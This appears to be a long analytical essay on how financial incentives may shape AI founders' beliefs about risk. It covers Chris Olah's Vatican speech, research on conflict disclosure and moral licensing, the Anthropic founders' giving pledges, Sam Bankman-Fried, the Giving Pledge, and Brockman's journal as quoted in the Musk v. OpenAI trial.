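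He concluded that AI needs critics who don't share those incentives, pay close attention and are willing to say hard things. Computer scientists could not settle the matter themselves, because AI raises questions for philosophy, religion and society. Developers grow AI models rather than designing every part, he explained, and don't fully understand the result. He then asked the Church for help with three questions:

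- **The global poor.** AI might replace human labour on a very large scale, while a few wealthy countries do most of the development. Nobody has a mechanism for sharing the gains worldwide.
- **Human flourishing.** Parents already worry about their children's minds, and workers about their jobs. Olah said that AI labs can't answer the question of what a good life would look like if AI models were everywhere.
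- **The nature of AI models.** Olah's own research team studies what happens inside them. It has found internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and he said he did not know what that meant.

He ended by asking for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and for moral voices that the incentives could not influence.

Olah's admission goes further than most because he accepted the central claim of motivated conviction, that incentives influence even sincere people. He also welcomed critics instead of questioning their motives. But even an accurate explanation can serve as an excuse, and saying that incentives always influence everyone could be a way to deny responsibility. Sykes and Matza mention observers who noticed, with some amusement, that many delinquents readily cited sociological explanations for their own behaviour. Olah's speech is less open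 to this charge than most because he used the explanation to ask for more scrutiny.

In his speech, Olah mentioned commercial pressure on companies but not his own shares. He talked about the unfair division of AI's gains between countries but didn't discuss the division between founders and everyone else. He said that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", without addressing whether Anthropic should help bring it about. He also didn't offer the critics any power over Anthropic's decisions. OSV News, a Catholic news service, called the speech humble and open to collaboration but saw "stark differences" between the industry's realities and what the pope was asking for.

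### Does admitting a conflict reduce it?

Doctors, financial advisers and auditors often have to disclose their conflicts of interest, on the theory that clients can then allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars better. The estimators and some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, but other advisers earned more when the estimates were too high.

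Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate.

According to Cain and colleagues, the advisers exaggerated more to compensate because they expected clients to discount their advice. They also felt that exaggerating was more acceptable once they had given a warning, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in later experiments, published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, describes how patients and clients may trust an adviser less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to comply, partly because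 refusing would look like an accusation.

*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) cites three other experiments in which disclosure improved the quality of advice. Penalties for bad advice, feedback on past advice and professional norms may all make a difference, and competition can too. After another experiment with coin jars, Deck and Tracy concluded in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

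AI leaders have reputations to protect, and journalists check what they say, so they may be less likely than the anonymous advisers to exaggerate after admitting a conflict. But clients can seldom check advice about catastrophic risk the way they can check the value of a jar of coins. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that the experiments with encouraging results about disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. It also argues that in medicine, where bias is often unintentional, conflicts remain dangerous even after disclosure.

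The same problem would arise with a founder whose conviction is motivated, and listeners would not know how far to correct for the bias. Suppose Daniel announces his shareholding and then puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent. Listeners could infer from the shareholding that his estimate may be too low, but not whether an unbiased estimate would be 16 percent or 30. Outside critics of the kind Olah asked for could make their own estimate if Daniel's company let them see the evidence behind his.

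## Pledges to give the money away

Listeners might worry less about Daniel's shareholding if he had promised to give most of it to charity. Anthropic's seven founders have made that promise, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also set shares aside for good causes.

### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity in the company. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a page on a little-known site that quotes the documents at length, reports that Anthropic says they made the pledges when they started the company. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes the pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

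The seven held about 1.69 billion shares before the IPO, so the size of the promise depends on the share price:

| Share price | All the founders' shares | The pledged 80 percent | What each founder would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58.90, the private sale in spring 2026 | $99 billion | $79 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $83, the IPO | $140 billion | $112 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $121.04, the close on 3 December | $205 billion | $164 billion | $5.8 billion |

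These figures exclude the roughly 1.4 percent that each founder sold in the IPO. It isn't clear whether the pledge covers the cash from that sale.

One founder, Dario Amodei, has visibly started giving. Lichtenberg found that 4.6 million of the shares listed under his name are in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity where the donor gives up ownership immediately and recommends grants later, with no deadline. Amodei still votes those shares but can't take them back. At the December price they were worth about $560 million, or roughly 2 percent of what he has pledged. The other founders may also have given away shares that the table doesn't show, since it would leave out any they no longer vote.

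The founders could give away much more than 80 percent without losing their say in the company. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), each founder helps direct the founders' joint 50.1 percent of the votes as long as they keep 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares they held at the IPO. A founder with 240 million shares would need to keep 4.8 million, worth about $400 million at the IPO price.

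Anthropic itself has made a separate commitment, the Public Benefit Fund, which it announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose out because of AI. It holds 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the IPO price. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity. Anthropic's board decides where the money goes until it approves a way of governing the fund, and Anthropic has published no timetable for spending the money.

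The board may also enlarge the fund by up to 2 percent of the company each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone, starting from $83, so the first milestone is $124.50. The stock came within 33 cents of that on 4 December, but to meet a milestone, the price must have closed above it on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days.

Employees make up the third part. About half of them pledge some of their shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic would add $53 billion. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* covers the cost of the added shares, which falls on Anthropic's other shareholders.

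Anthropic says that all this comes to roughly 20 percent of its shares. It gives no breakdown, but the fund is 5 percent, the founders' pledges are about 8 percent, and TechCrunch's estimates for employees imply nearly 5 percent more. The founders' pledges are therefore the largest part, and the founders are free to cancel them.

Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic announced the fund shortly before its IPO, as the public was turning against AI. Public relations may well have influenced the timing, but the founders' interest in charity predates the announcement. Co-founder Jared Kaplan says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that he and Amodei got to know each other as doctoral students on a car journey, discussing which charities do the most good.

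### OpenAI's foundation and the other leaders

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That makes it the largest American charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity in OpenAI, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares.

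The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned at the end of the year. It had received the shares only that October and couldn't easily sell them. Over eight months of 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

This fortune replaced the nonprofit's older claim to everything above the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI's leaders did not donate it, so it is little evidence of what they would give up. Altman made a personal promise in May 2024, when he and his husband signed the Giving Pledge, a public commitment by very rich people to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills.

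Musk signed the same pledge in 2012. Fortune reported in November 2026 that he spends about an hour a week on his $16 billion foundation, and that most of its giving in 2025 went to another of his nonprofits. Hassabis does not seem to have made a similar promise.

### How far a pledge shrinks the stake

A founder who expects to give four-fifths of their shares to charity still has a reason to believe whatever raises the share price if they care about the charities, because a higher price makes the donation larger. If they care only about their own money, they have a fifth as much reason to believe it as they would if they kept all their shares.

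Let *a* be the value the founder places on a dollar for charity, compared with a dollar for themselves. When the shares gain a dollar, 20 cents go to the founder and 80 cents to charity, so the stake is 0.2 + 0.8*a* times its original size. In the simple model of distorted belief, a founder with the full stake underestimated a 30 percent chance of catastrophe by 3 points. The pledge would change that as follows:

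| Value of a charity dollar (*a*) | Size of the stake | Distortion | Founder's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 points | 29.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 points | 28.2% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3 points | 27% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 points | 25.8% |

A value above 1 is quite possible for a billionaire, because another dollar would hardly matter to them but could help to buy a mosquito net. By this calculation, a pledge does most to correct a selfish founder's judgement and could make a generous founder's judgement worse.

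However, founders who care about strangers enough to give them billions should also care about the strangers a catastrophe would kill. That gives them more reason to avoid a mistake, which reduces the bias in their judgment. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the bias that comes from wanting money to give away, but donations are easier to picture than a disaster that may never happen, and founders get thanked for them.

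The founders can revoke the pledge, so even a selfish founder's stake may shrink less than in the first row. A founder who sees a 30 percent chance of keeping everything can expect to keep 44 percent of any gain on average, instead of 20 percent.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna went further. Their spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they moved the Anthropic shares they had bought as early investors into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. This removes their private gain, though they may still want the shares to do well for the sake of the causes they support. Giving away shares also doesn't affect a leader's interest in control or status, and a reputation for generosity may increase their status.

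### Good deeds as a licence

A pledge could also make a founder less careful about everything else, because people who have done something good may feel freer to do something questionable. Cain and colleagues saw this effect, called moral licensing, in advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller described the effect in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In one experiment, students chose the best of several applicants for a job. For some students, the strongest applicant was Black, and most of them picked him. All the students then read about a vacancy in a police force with racist officers and said whether it suited a white candidate better. Those who had chosen a Black applicant were more willing to say that it did. In another experiment, people with such credentials spoke more freely even when their audience didn't know about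 the credentials, which suggested that the credentials had reassured the speakers themselves.

Similarly, a founder who has promised $23 billion to charity might approve a release after limited safety testing without wondering whether they were being greedy, because the promise seems to show that they aren't.

The evidence for licensing has weakened as researchers have studied it more closely. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that were right, the typical person who had just done good would behave worse than about 62 percent of people who hadn't. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign that journals were passing over studies that failed to find the effect.

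In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in two ways. One method reduced the effect to 0.18 standard deviations and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero. They thought the true effect might lie between the two figures.

Licensing may still matter for founders because they pledged publicly. Amanda Rotella and colleagues later combined more than 100 experiments and found a licensing effect of about 0.61 standard deviations when other people had watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. This suggests, contrary to Monin and Miller's second experiment, that licensing depends more on reputation than on an easy conscience. If so, founders may worry less about how a risky decision will look once the public thinks they are generous.

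The founders also haven't yet done most of the giving, but there is some evidence that intending to do good is enough to make people behave worse. Jessica Cascio and Ashby Plant reported in 2015 that people who expected to do a good deed later, such as donating blood, gave more racially biased answers in the meantime. But those experiments belong to the same literature, in which effects tend to be exaggerated. Good deeds can also have the opposite effect, since people who see themselves as generous often try to live up to it.

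### Wanting a high share price for other people's sake

The pledge also gives founders an unselfish reason, on top of the selfish one, to want a higher share price. A 10 percent rise adds about $2.9 billion to a founder's holding, of which $2.3 billion is for charity. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that its best ones save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, $2.3 billion would save 460,000 people. The charities couldn't spend that much without the cost per life rising, and they would lose little if the share price fell for two months and then recovered. Even so, a founder who is deciding whether to delay a model could come to see caution as taking medicine away from children.

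Anthropic's fund also means that people inside the company can tell themselves that its growth is a form of charity. If the share price rose by half from $83 and stayed there, and the board then added the full 2 percent, the fund would grow from $70 billion to more than $145 billion. Anthropic presents this as an advantage of the design, because the public's share grows with the company.

*Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (Scott Wiltermuth, 2011) reports four experiments in which participants could earn more money by overstating how well they had done on a task. They did so more often when they split the extra money with another person than when they kept it all, even if the other person was an anonymous stranger. In three of the experiments, they also judged the overstatement to be less unethical when someone else benefited.

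The sums were small, and Wiltermuth studied deliberate cheating, whereas a founder with a motivated conviction isn't aware of doing anything wrong. But the result bears on how people judge themselves. Someone raising money for the poor has less reason to check their own reasoning than someone about to enrich only themselves, and may have colleagues who feel awkward about questioning them.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

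Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the best-known example of charity going badly wrong. As a student he decided to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible to donate it, an idea popular in effective altruism. He became a billionaire, set up a charitable fund and signed the Giving Pledge in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and it emerged that he had used billions of dollars of customers' deposits for his trading firm's debts, investments, political donations and charity. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

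Caroline Ellison, who ran the trading firm, testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his view that people should do whatever produces the most good. She also said he would accept a coin toss in which tails destroyed the world, as long as heads made it more than twice as good. If she was right, his wish to help others removed a restraint that an ordinary greedy person might have kept.

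Other evidence suggests that he talked about ethics strategically. In messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper after the collapse, he described such talk as "this dumb game we woke westerners play". He later said he meant companies that polish their image. Outsiders still can't tell whether he stole so that he could give more away or used his giving to look trustworthy.

Some of Anthropic's early staff came from the same movement as Bankman-Fried, and his companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. He and Anthropic's founders all pledged to give away most of their fortunes, whose size depended on taking large risks that other people shared.

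The comparison is limited because Bankman-Fried secretly took his customers' money, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's founders did anything similar. His case is also famous because it ended in disaster, while many people have earned to give for years in ordinary jobs without harming anyone. It shows that someone can publicly promise to give and still behave very badly, but not that such promises make bad conduct more likely.

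### How often billionaires keep such promises

The Giving Pledge is the best record of how promises like the founders' turn out. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started it in 2010, and more than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed. Like the Anthropic pledge, it is not legally binding.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group that favours higher taxes on the rich, reviewed signers' giving in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). By its count, eight of the 22 signers who had died had given away at least half of their wealth, either before death or through their estates. Among the living Americans who signed in the first year, only one couple, John and Laura Arnold, had done so. The combined wealth of the 32 first-year signers who were still billionaires had grown 166 percent after inflation.

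The Giving Pledge called the report misleading, and said that it relied on incomplete data and left out significant forms of giving. Several disagreements about counting lie behind this:

- **Time.** Signers can wait until they die, so a living billionaire who has given little hasn't broken the promise. Estates can also take years to settle. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, died in 2018, and in 2025 his estate was still selling a basketball team to raise money for charity.
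- **Half of what?** Buffett had about $47 billion when he signed. By 2025 he had given away more than $60 billion, but his remaining shares had risen so much that he still had about $150 billion. He has given more than his whole fortune of 2010, but well under half of what he has had since.
- **What counts as given.** The institute estimated that about 80 percent of the early signers' donations went to private foundations, often their own. The donor can't take that money back, but a charity that feeds people may not see it for decades.

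The benchmark for Anthropic's founders is therefore vague and not very encouraging. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects people who made their money from AI to feel more urgency, because they think the technology could soon transform or endanger the world. The founders' promise is also stricter than the Giving Pledge, at 80 percent of their wealth instead of half, but their wealth, like Buffett's, could grow faster than they give it away.

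### Who benefits from the giving

Some critics object to this kind of philanthropy even when donors keep their word. In *Winners Take All* (2018), the journalist Anand Giridharadas argues that rich people prefer to help in ways that don't change the arrangements that made them rich. They will pay for a training scheme, for example, but won't support stronger unions or higher taxes. In his view, their generosity then makes those arrangements look fairer and weakens demands to change them.

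The sociologist Linsey McGoey makes a related case in *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), which is mainly about the Gates Foundation. She objects that large foundations influence public policy without answering to voters, and that some of their grants go to profitable companies such as Mastercard. Taxpayers also bear part of the cost of donations. An Anthropic founder who sold $1 billion of shares would owe up to about $238 million in federal tax on the gain, but none of it if they donated the shares instead.

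The argument against Anthropic would be that its founders, by promising billions to workers displaced by AI, have made it easier to displace them, and that the founders will decide by themselves what those workers need. Part of this doesn't fit Amodei well, since he has called for higher taxes on people like himself and suggested taxing AI companies. But he and the other founders would still choose who receives $112 billion, more than most governments spend in a year.

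The usual reply is that the recipients benefit whatever the donor's motive, just as a drowning man benefits from Mill's rescuer even if the rescuer hopes for a reward. Coefficient Giving, the organisation through which Moskovitz and Tuna donate, has raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. At $5,000 a life, that would save about 200,000 people, whether or not the donors wanted praise. Someone who would prefer to tax the money also has to show that a government would collect it and spend it equally well.

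That is a good defence of giving the money away, but not of how the founders earned it. A donation can help its recipients even if the company that funded it has put them in danger.

The money may also affect the people who judge AI companies. In 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained in a memo that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle disagreement among scientists. Nonprofits, including some that work on AI safety, are now preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff. A safety group that hopes for those donations has a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise, which makes it less independent than the critics Olah asked for at the Vatican.

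## Private records against public statements: Musk v. OpenAI

Leaders know that other people will judge their pledges and speeches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to have written his journal only for himself, but Musk's lawyers obtained it after Musk sued OpenAI. The journal, emails and notes of calls show how the founders talked about money and control in 2017, before any of them owned a share in OpenAI.

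Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity he funded and made themselves rich. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, two claims remained when the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026: breach of charitable trust, which broadly means using a charity's assets against its purpose, and unjust enrichment. Musk wanted up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation. The money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he couldn't control it and owned a competitor.

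### August 2017: the billion-dollar question

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in its announcement that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI says that in early 2017 the founders realised AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They began to discuss a for-profit company.

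That August, Brockman compared the two paths in his journal and wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A nonprofit has no shares, so it could not have given him a stake worth that much. Under one proposal from that period, Musk would have held a bare majority of the shares, and Brockman and Sutskever 11 percent each, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. Brockman's stake would have been worth $1 billion once the company was worth about $9 billion, provided new investors didn't dilute it.

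Brockman testified that he meant a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. By that account, the money was a reward for the work rather than its purpose. He also repeatedly defended OpenAI's commitment to its mission and pointed out that its nonprofit now has a stake worth as much as $200 billion.

Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that Brockman had ended up with about $30 billion and had paid nothing for his shares. Molo had him confirm that he owed the nonprofit a legal duty to carry out its mission, then asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion. Brockman struggled to answer directly, then conceded that he had not.

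The question was more dramatic than informative, because Brockman had written down a sum he hoped for and never promised to stop there. Still, if $1 billion was enough to make the work worthwhile, he didn't need the other $29 billion as an incentive, and he seems to have had no ready explanation for keeping it.

The August entry shows that Brockman was thinking about making a fortune while deciding what form OpenAI should take. That hope could therefore have influenced his decision, but the entry doesn't show that it did. The nonprofit was short of money, and Musk had also concluded that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, though he expected to own most of it.

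The entry is weaker evidence of strategic speech, because the 2015 announcement was about OpenAI's needs rather than its founders' personal wishes. A person can also want both to benefit humanity and to become a billionaire.

### September 2017: doubts about Musk and Altman

On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a joint email about their concerns. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

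Brockman and Sutskever had worked with Altman for almost two years and still could not tell what drove him, so interviews may not reveal his motives to outsiders either. The email also put a lucrative deal at risk, which is some evidence that the founders cared who controlled AGI for reasons other than money.

Musk then threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman gave a similar assurance, according to Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026). Musk's case relied heavily on comparing those assurances with what Brockman wrote seven weeks later.

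### November 2017: what to tell Musk

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains long extracts from notes Brockman wrote on 6 November, before and after a meeting with Musk. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He meant a public benefit corporation, the for-profit form that Anthropic also uses.

He then worked out what they could honestly tell Musk. They could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Instead, they would say they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. Further on, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected a nasty fight if they turned OpenAI into a business, and thought Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

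After the meeting, Brockman's tone changed. He wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that Musk was "really not an idiot".

OpenAI says these passages concern an offer Musk made to Brockman and Sutskever. He had asked them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time, and promising not to recruit colleagues away. They didn't accept because they thought it would be deceptive to agree and then create a for-profit company without his approval. OpenAI adds that nobody lied to Musk and that he already knew they preferred a for-profit company.

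That explanation fits the sentence about a lie well, since Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break. It fits less well with the passage where he expected Musk's accusation to be correct. The statement he planned to make was true but left out that he wanted Musk gone. This is strategic speech, though it concerned Musk's future at OpenAI rather than whether OpenAI's work was good for humanity.

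The "morally bankrupt" passage is evidence that Brockman had a conscience, because he wasn't writing to impress anyone. The remark that Musk was no idiot suggests that Brockman was also thinking about whether they would get away with it. Neither remark shows much about whether he believed in the mission.

A better test is whether Brockman kept to his moral standard afterwards. Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI set up its profit-making arm in 2019 without him. Brockman may have honestly reasoned that nobody can steal a charity from someone who has left it. Or he may have relaxed the standard once keeping to it would have cost him a fortune, which would fit self-justification. Journal entries from 2018 and 2019 could help separate these explanations if they showed the reasons he gave himself at the time.

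Brockman's ranking of his options also suggests that he wasn't motivated only by money. He put a suitably controlled B-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do "our own thing" third. Someone who cared only about money would probably have ranked a new company, where he could own a large share, above a nonprofit, where he could own nothing. But starting again would have been risky, so the ranking is only modest evidence that he valued the work for its own sake.

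The other passage is an unusually frank record of a founder enjoying the prospect of status. Musk had told Brockman that nobody would give a nonprofit billions of dollars. Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, they would have shown Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

The notes also record that Altman privately told Brockman and Sutskever he cared most about "optimum output", and that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should work out how to do the B-corp. Musk's side could fairly call this a quick change from Altman's earlier enthusiasm for the nonprofit. But Altman also called his views weakly held, and he seems to have mostly wanted to keep two valuable colleagues. On this evidence, his assurance to Musk in September may have been sincere but not very firm.

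### What Musk wanted

Musk's side presented him as the founder who had defended the charity. The records from 2017 show that he also wanted a for-profit company under his control.

In a call that September, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to a B-corp or an ordinary company that was still essentially philanthropic. According to OpenAI's notes of the call, he added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground", which he called vital. This is good evidence that Musk was thinking about how the change would look, but not that he thought it was wrong, since someone who believes in a mission may also worry about losing public trust in it.

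By OpenAI's account, Musk said he needed and deserved a majority of the shares, and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. He said he needed full control because he had suffered in the past from not having it. When succession came up, he surprised the others in the discussion by talking about his children controlling AGI. Altman repeated the point about the children in court, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

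These descriptions come from Musk's opponents, but he confirmed part of them. He testified that the founders had considered giving him a majority interest and four of twelve board seats, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Until other people filled the remaining five seats, he could have outvoted the other three founders. Musk said his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined.

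If OpenAI's account of the Mars demand is accurate, Musk told colleagues in 2017 much the same thing he told the public in 2021, when he said he was accumulating resources to make life multiplanetary. That consistency suggests his public statements about Mars were sincere. The account also implies that he wanted a large share of an AI company partly for a purpose unrelated to making AI safe.

Musk's demand for control is harder to interpret, because either a careful founder or a self-serving one could have made it. Brockman and Sutskever knew his reasons and were not convinced, but they would have lost power if he had gained control.

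After the negotiations failed, Musk proposed to fold OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI, he said that even a for-profit OpenAI could never have raised enough money on its own, and that joining Tesla was the only way to achieve its mission. He was wrong about the money, since OpenAI later raised billions of dollars from Microsoft and other investors, but he may well have believed it at the time. The merger would have put OpenAI's researchers inside a company that Musk ran and partly owned. By OpenAI's account, he had already asked several of them in early 2017 to help fix Tesla's self-driving software, and he later hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. In court, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt produced an email in which Musk said he had "no problem" with his brain-implant company Neuralink recruiting at OpenAI too.

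The Tesla proposal therefore fits motivated conviction well, since Musk started from a real problem, the cost of building AGI, and reached the conclusion that suited him best. Brockman expressed a sharper doubt in his November notes. After talking with Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, he wrote that Musk would never risk his personal money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?"

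The objection has some force, but Musk could have believed that AGI was coming and still doubted that OpenAI would build it. In late January 2018 he told the others that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the next month.

### Safety and who is in charge

At the trial, Musk testified that AI could end up "killing us all" unless the people in charge of it stood to make no profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Savitt didn't dispute that AI was dangerous, but over hours of questioning he implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge.

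The record contains a good deal of evidence that Savitt can use against Musk. Musk accepted a for-profit OpenAI in 2017 when he expected to control it, founded xAI as a for-profit company in 2023, and sued over OpenAI's conversion in 2024. When Savitt asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it created "some safety risk", and agreed that xAI had the same problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that the rewards for being first could make safety a lower priority. Under cross-examination, Russell agreed that this would apply to Musk as well if Tesla was developing AGI.

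Musk replied that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only turning a charity into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". That position is coherent for a donor with a legal complaint, but it doesn't explain why seeking profit would make OpenAI intolerably dangerous and xAI acceptable.

Musk's own company, xAI, got the lowest grade of the four companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. Motivated conviction explains both that grade and Savitt's pattern better than well-founded conviction does. Well-founded conviction could produce the pattern, because anyone who trusts their own judgement will worry more when others are in charge, but one would then expect xAI to be unusually careful. Strategic speech may explain some of what Musk said in court, where he had a case to win, but he didn't invent his worries for the jury, because he was already expressing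 fear of DeepMind in private emails in 2016.

OpenAI attributes the lawsuit to Musk's jealousy, his regret at leaving and his wish to derail a competitor. Because Musk wanted to take the company apart, its claims about his motives deserve as much suspicion as his claims about Brockman's.

Altman's credibility also came under attack. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified by video that Altman had sown distrust among executives and been deceptive with senior leaders, though she said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Testimony that he misled colleagues makes it more plausible in general that he spoke strategically, but it doesn't show that he was insincere about AI benefiting humanity.

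### Reading somebody else's journal

Almost all of these records that the public has seen came through lawyers or a company defending itself. In one filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of the call, he asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", but the filing left out the words about a transition from non-profit. The filing also quoted Brockman's conclusion that they truly wanted the B-corp, but left out Sutskever's remark, in the same day's notes, that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world".

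OpenAI restored those passages, but it also chose where its own extracts began and ended, and they contain gaps. The jury didn't hear everything either. OpenAI's lawyers wanted to introduce a message that they say Musk sent Brockman days before the trial, after Brockman had suggested that both sides drop their claims. In it, Musk allegedly warned that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge excluded it because the lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

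People also use journals to try out thoughts. WSJ's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes Brockman's entries as full of uncertainty, ambition and self-doubt. He wrote "What will take me to $1B?" as a question, and he may soon have given it little weight. In the November notes, he wants to remove Musk but also judges that taking the nonprofit from him would be wrong, so lawyers for either side could quote the notes to support their case.

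The journal also makes comparisons between the leaders unfair, because nobody has published a similar one by Musk, Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. Brockman may look more interested in money than they do only because he wrote his thoughts down and a court made him hand them over. After this trial, other founders will probably be more careful about what they write.

His testimony is weaker evidence than the entries. He was explaining a thought from almost nine years earlier, while holding a stake of about $30 billion and defending a lawsuit. He had since spent years describing OpenAI's mission to other people, which can change what a person believes about their own past, so he could have testified honestly and still misremembered why he wrote the line.

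The founders argued mostly about who should own and control OpenAI, and took it for granted that they should build AGI. The records show that money, pride and control were on their minds when they chose a structure, but contain little about whether these concerns had influenced their more basic belief that building AGI was good.

### What the court decided

In closing arguments, both sides asked the jury to decide whom to believe. Musk's lawyer, Molo, said the defendants "cannot win" if jurors didn't trust Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said no document or other witness supported Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

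The jury didn't answer that question. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune. On the verdict form, jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the allegations. The jury was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

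No court has therefore ruled on whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise, or on why they acted as they did. A full ruling might not have established their motives, since people can misuse a charity's assets while believing they are serving its purpose. Musk's fraud claims would have raised the question of whether Altman and Brockman meant what they told him, but he dropped those claims days before the trial.

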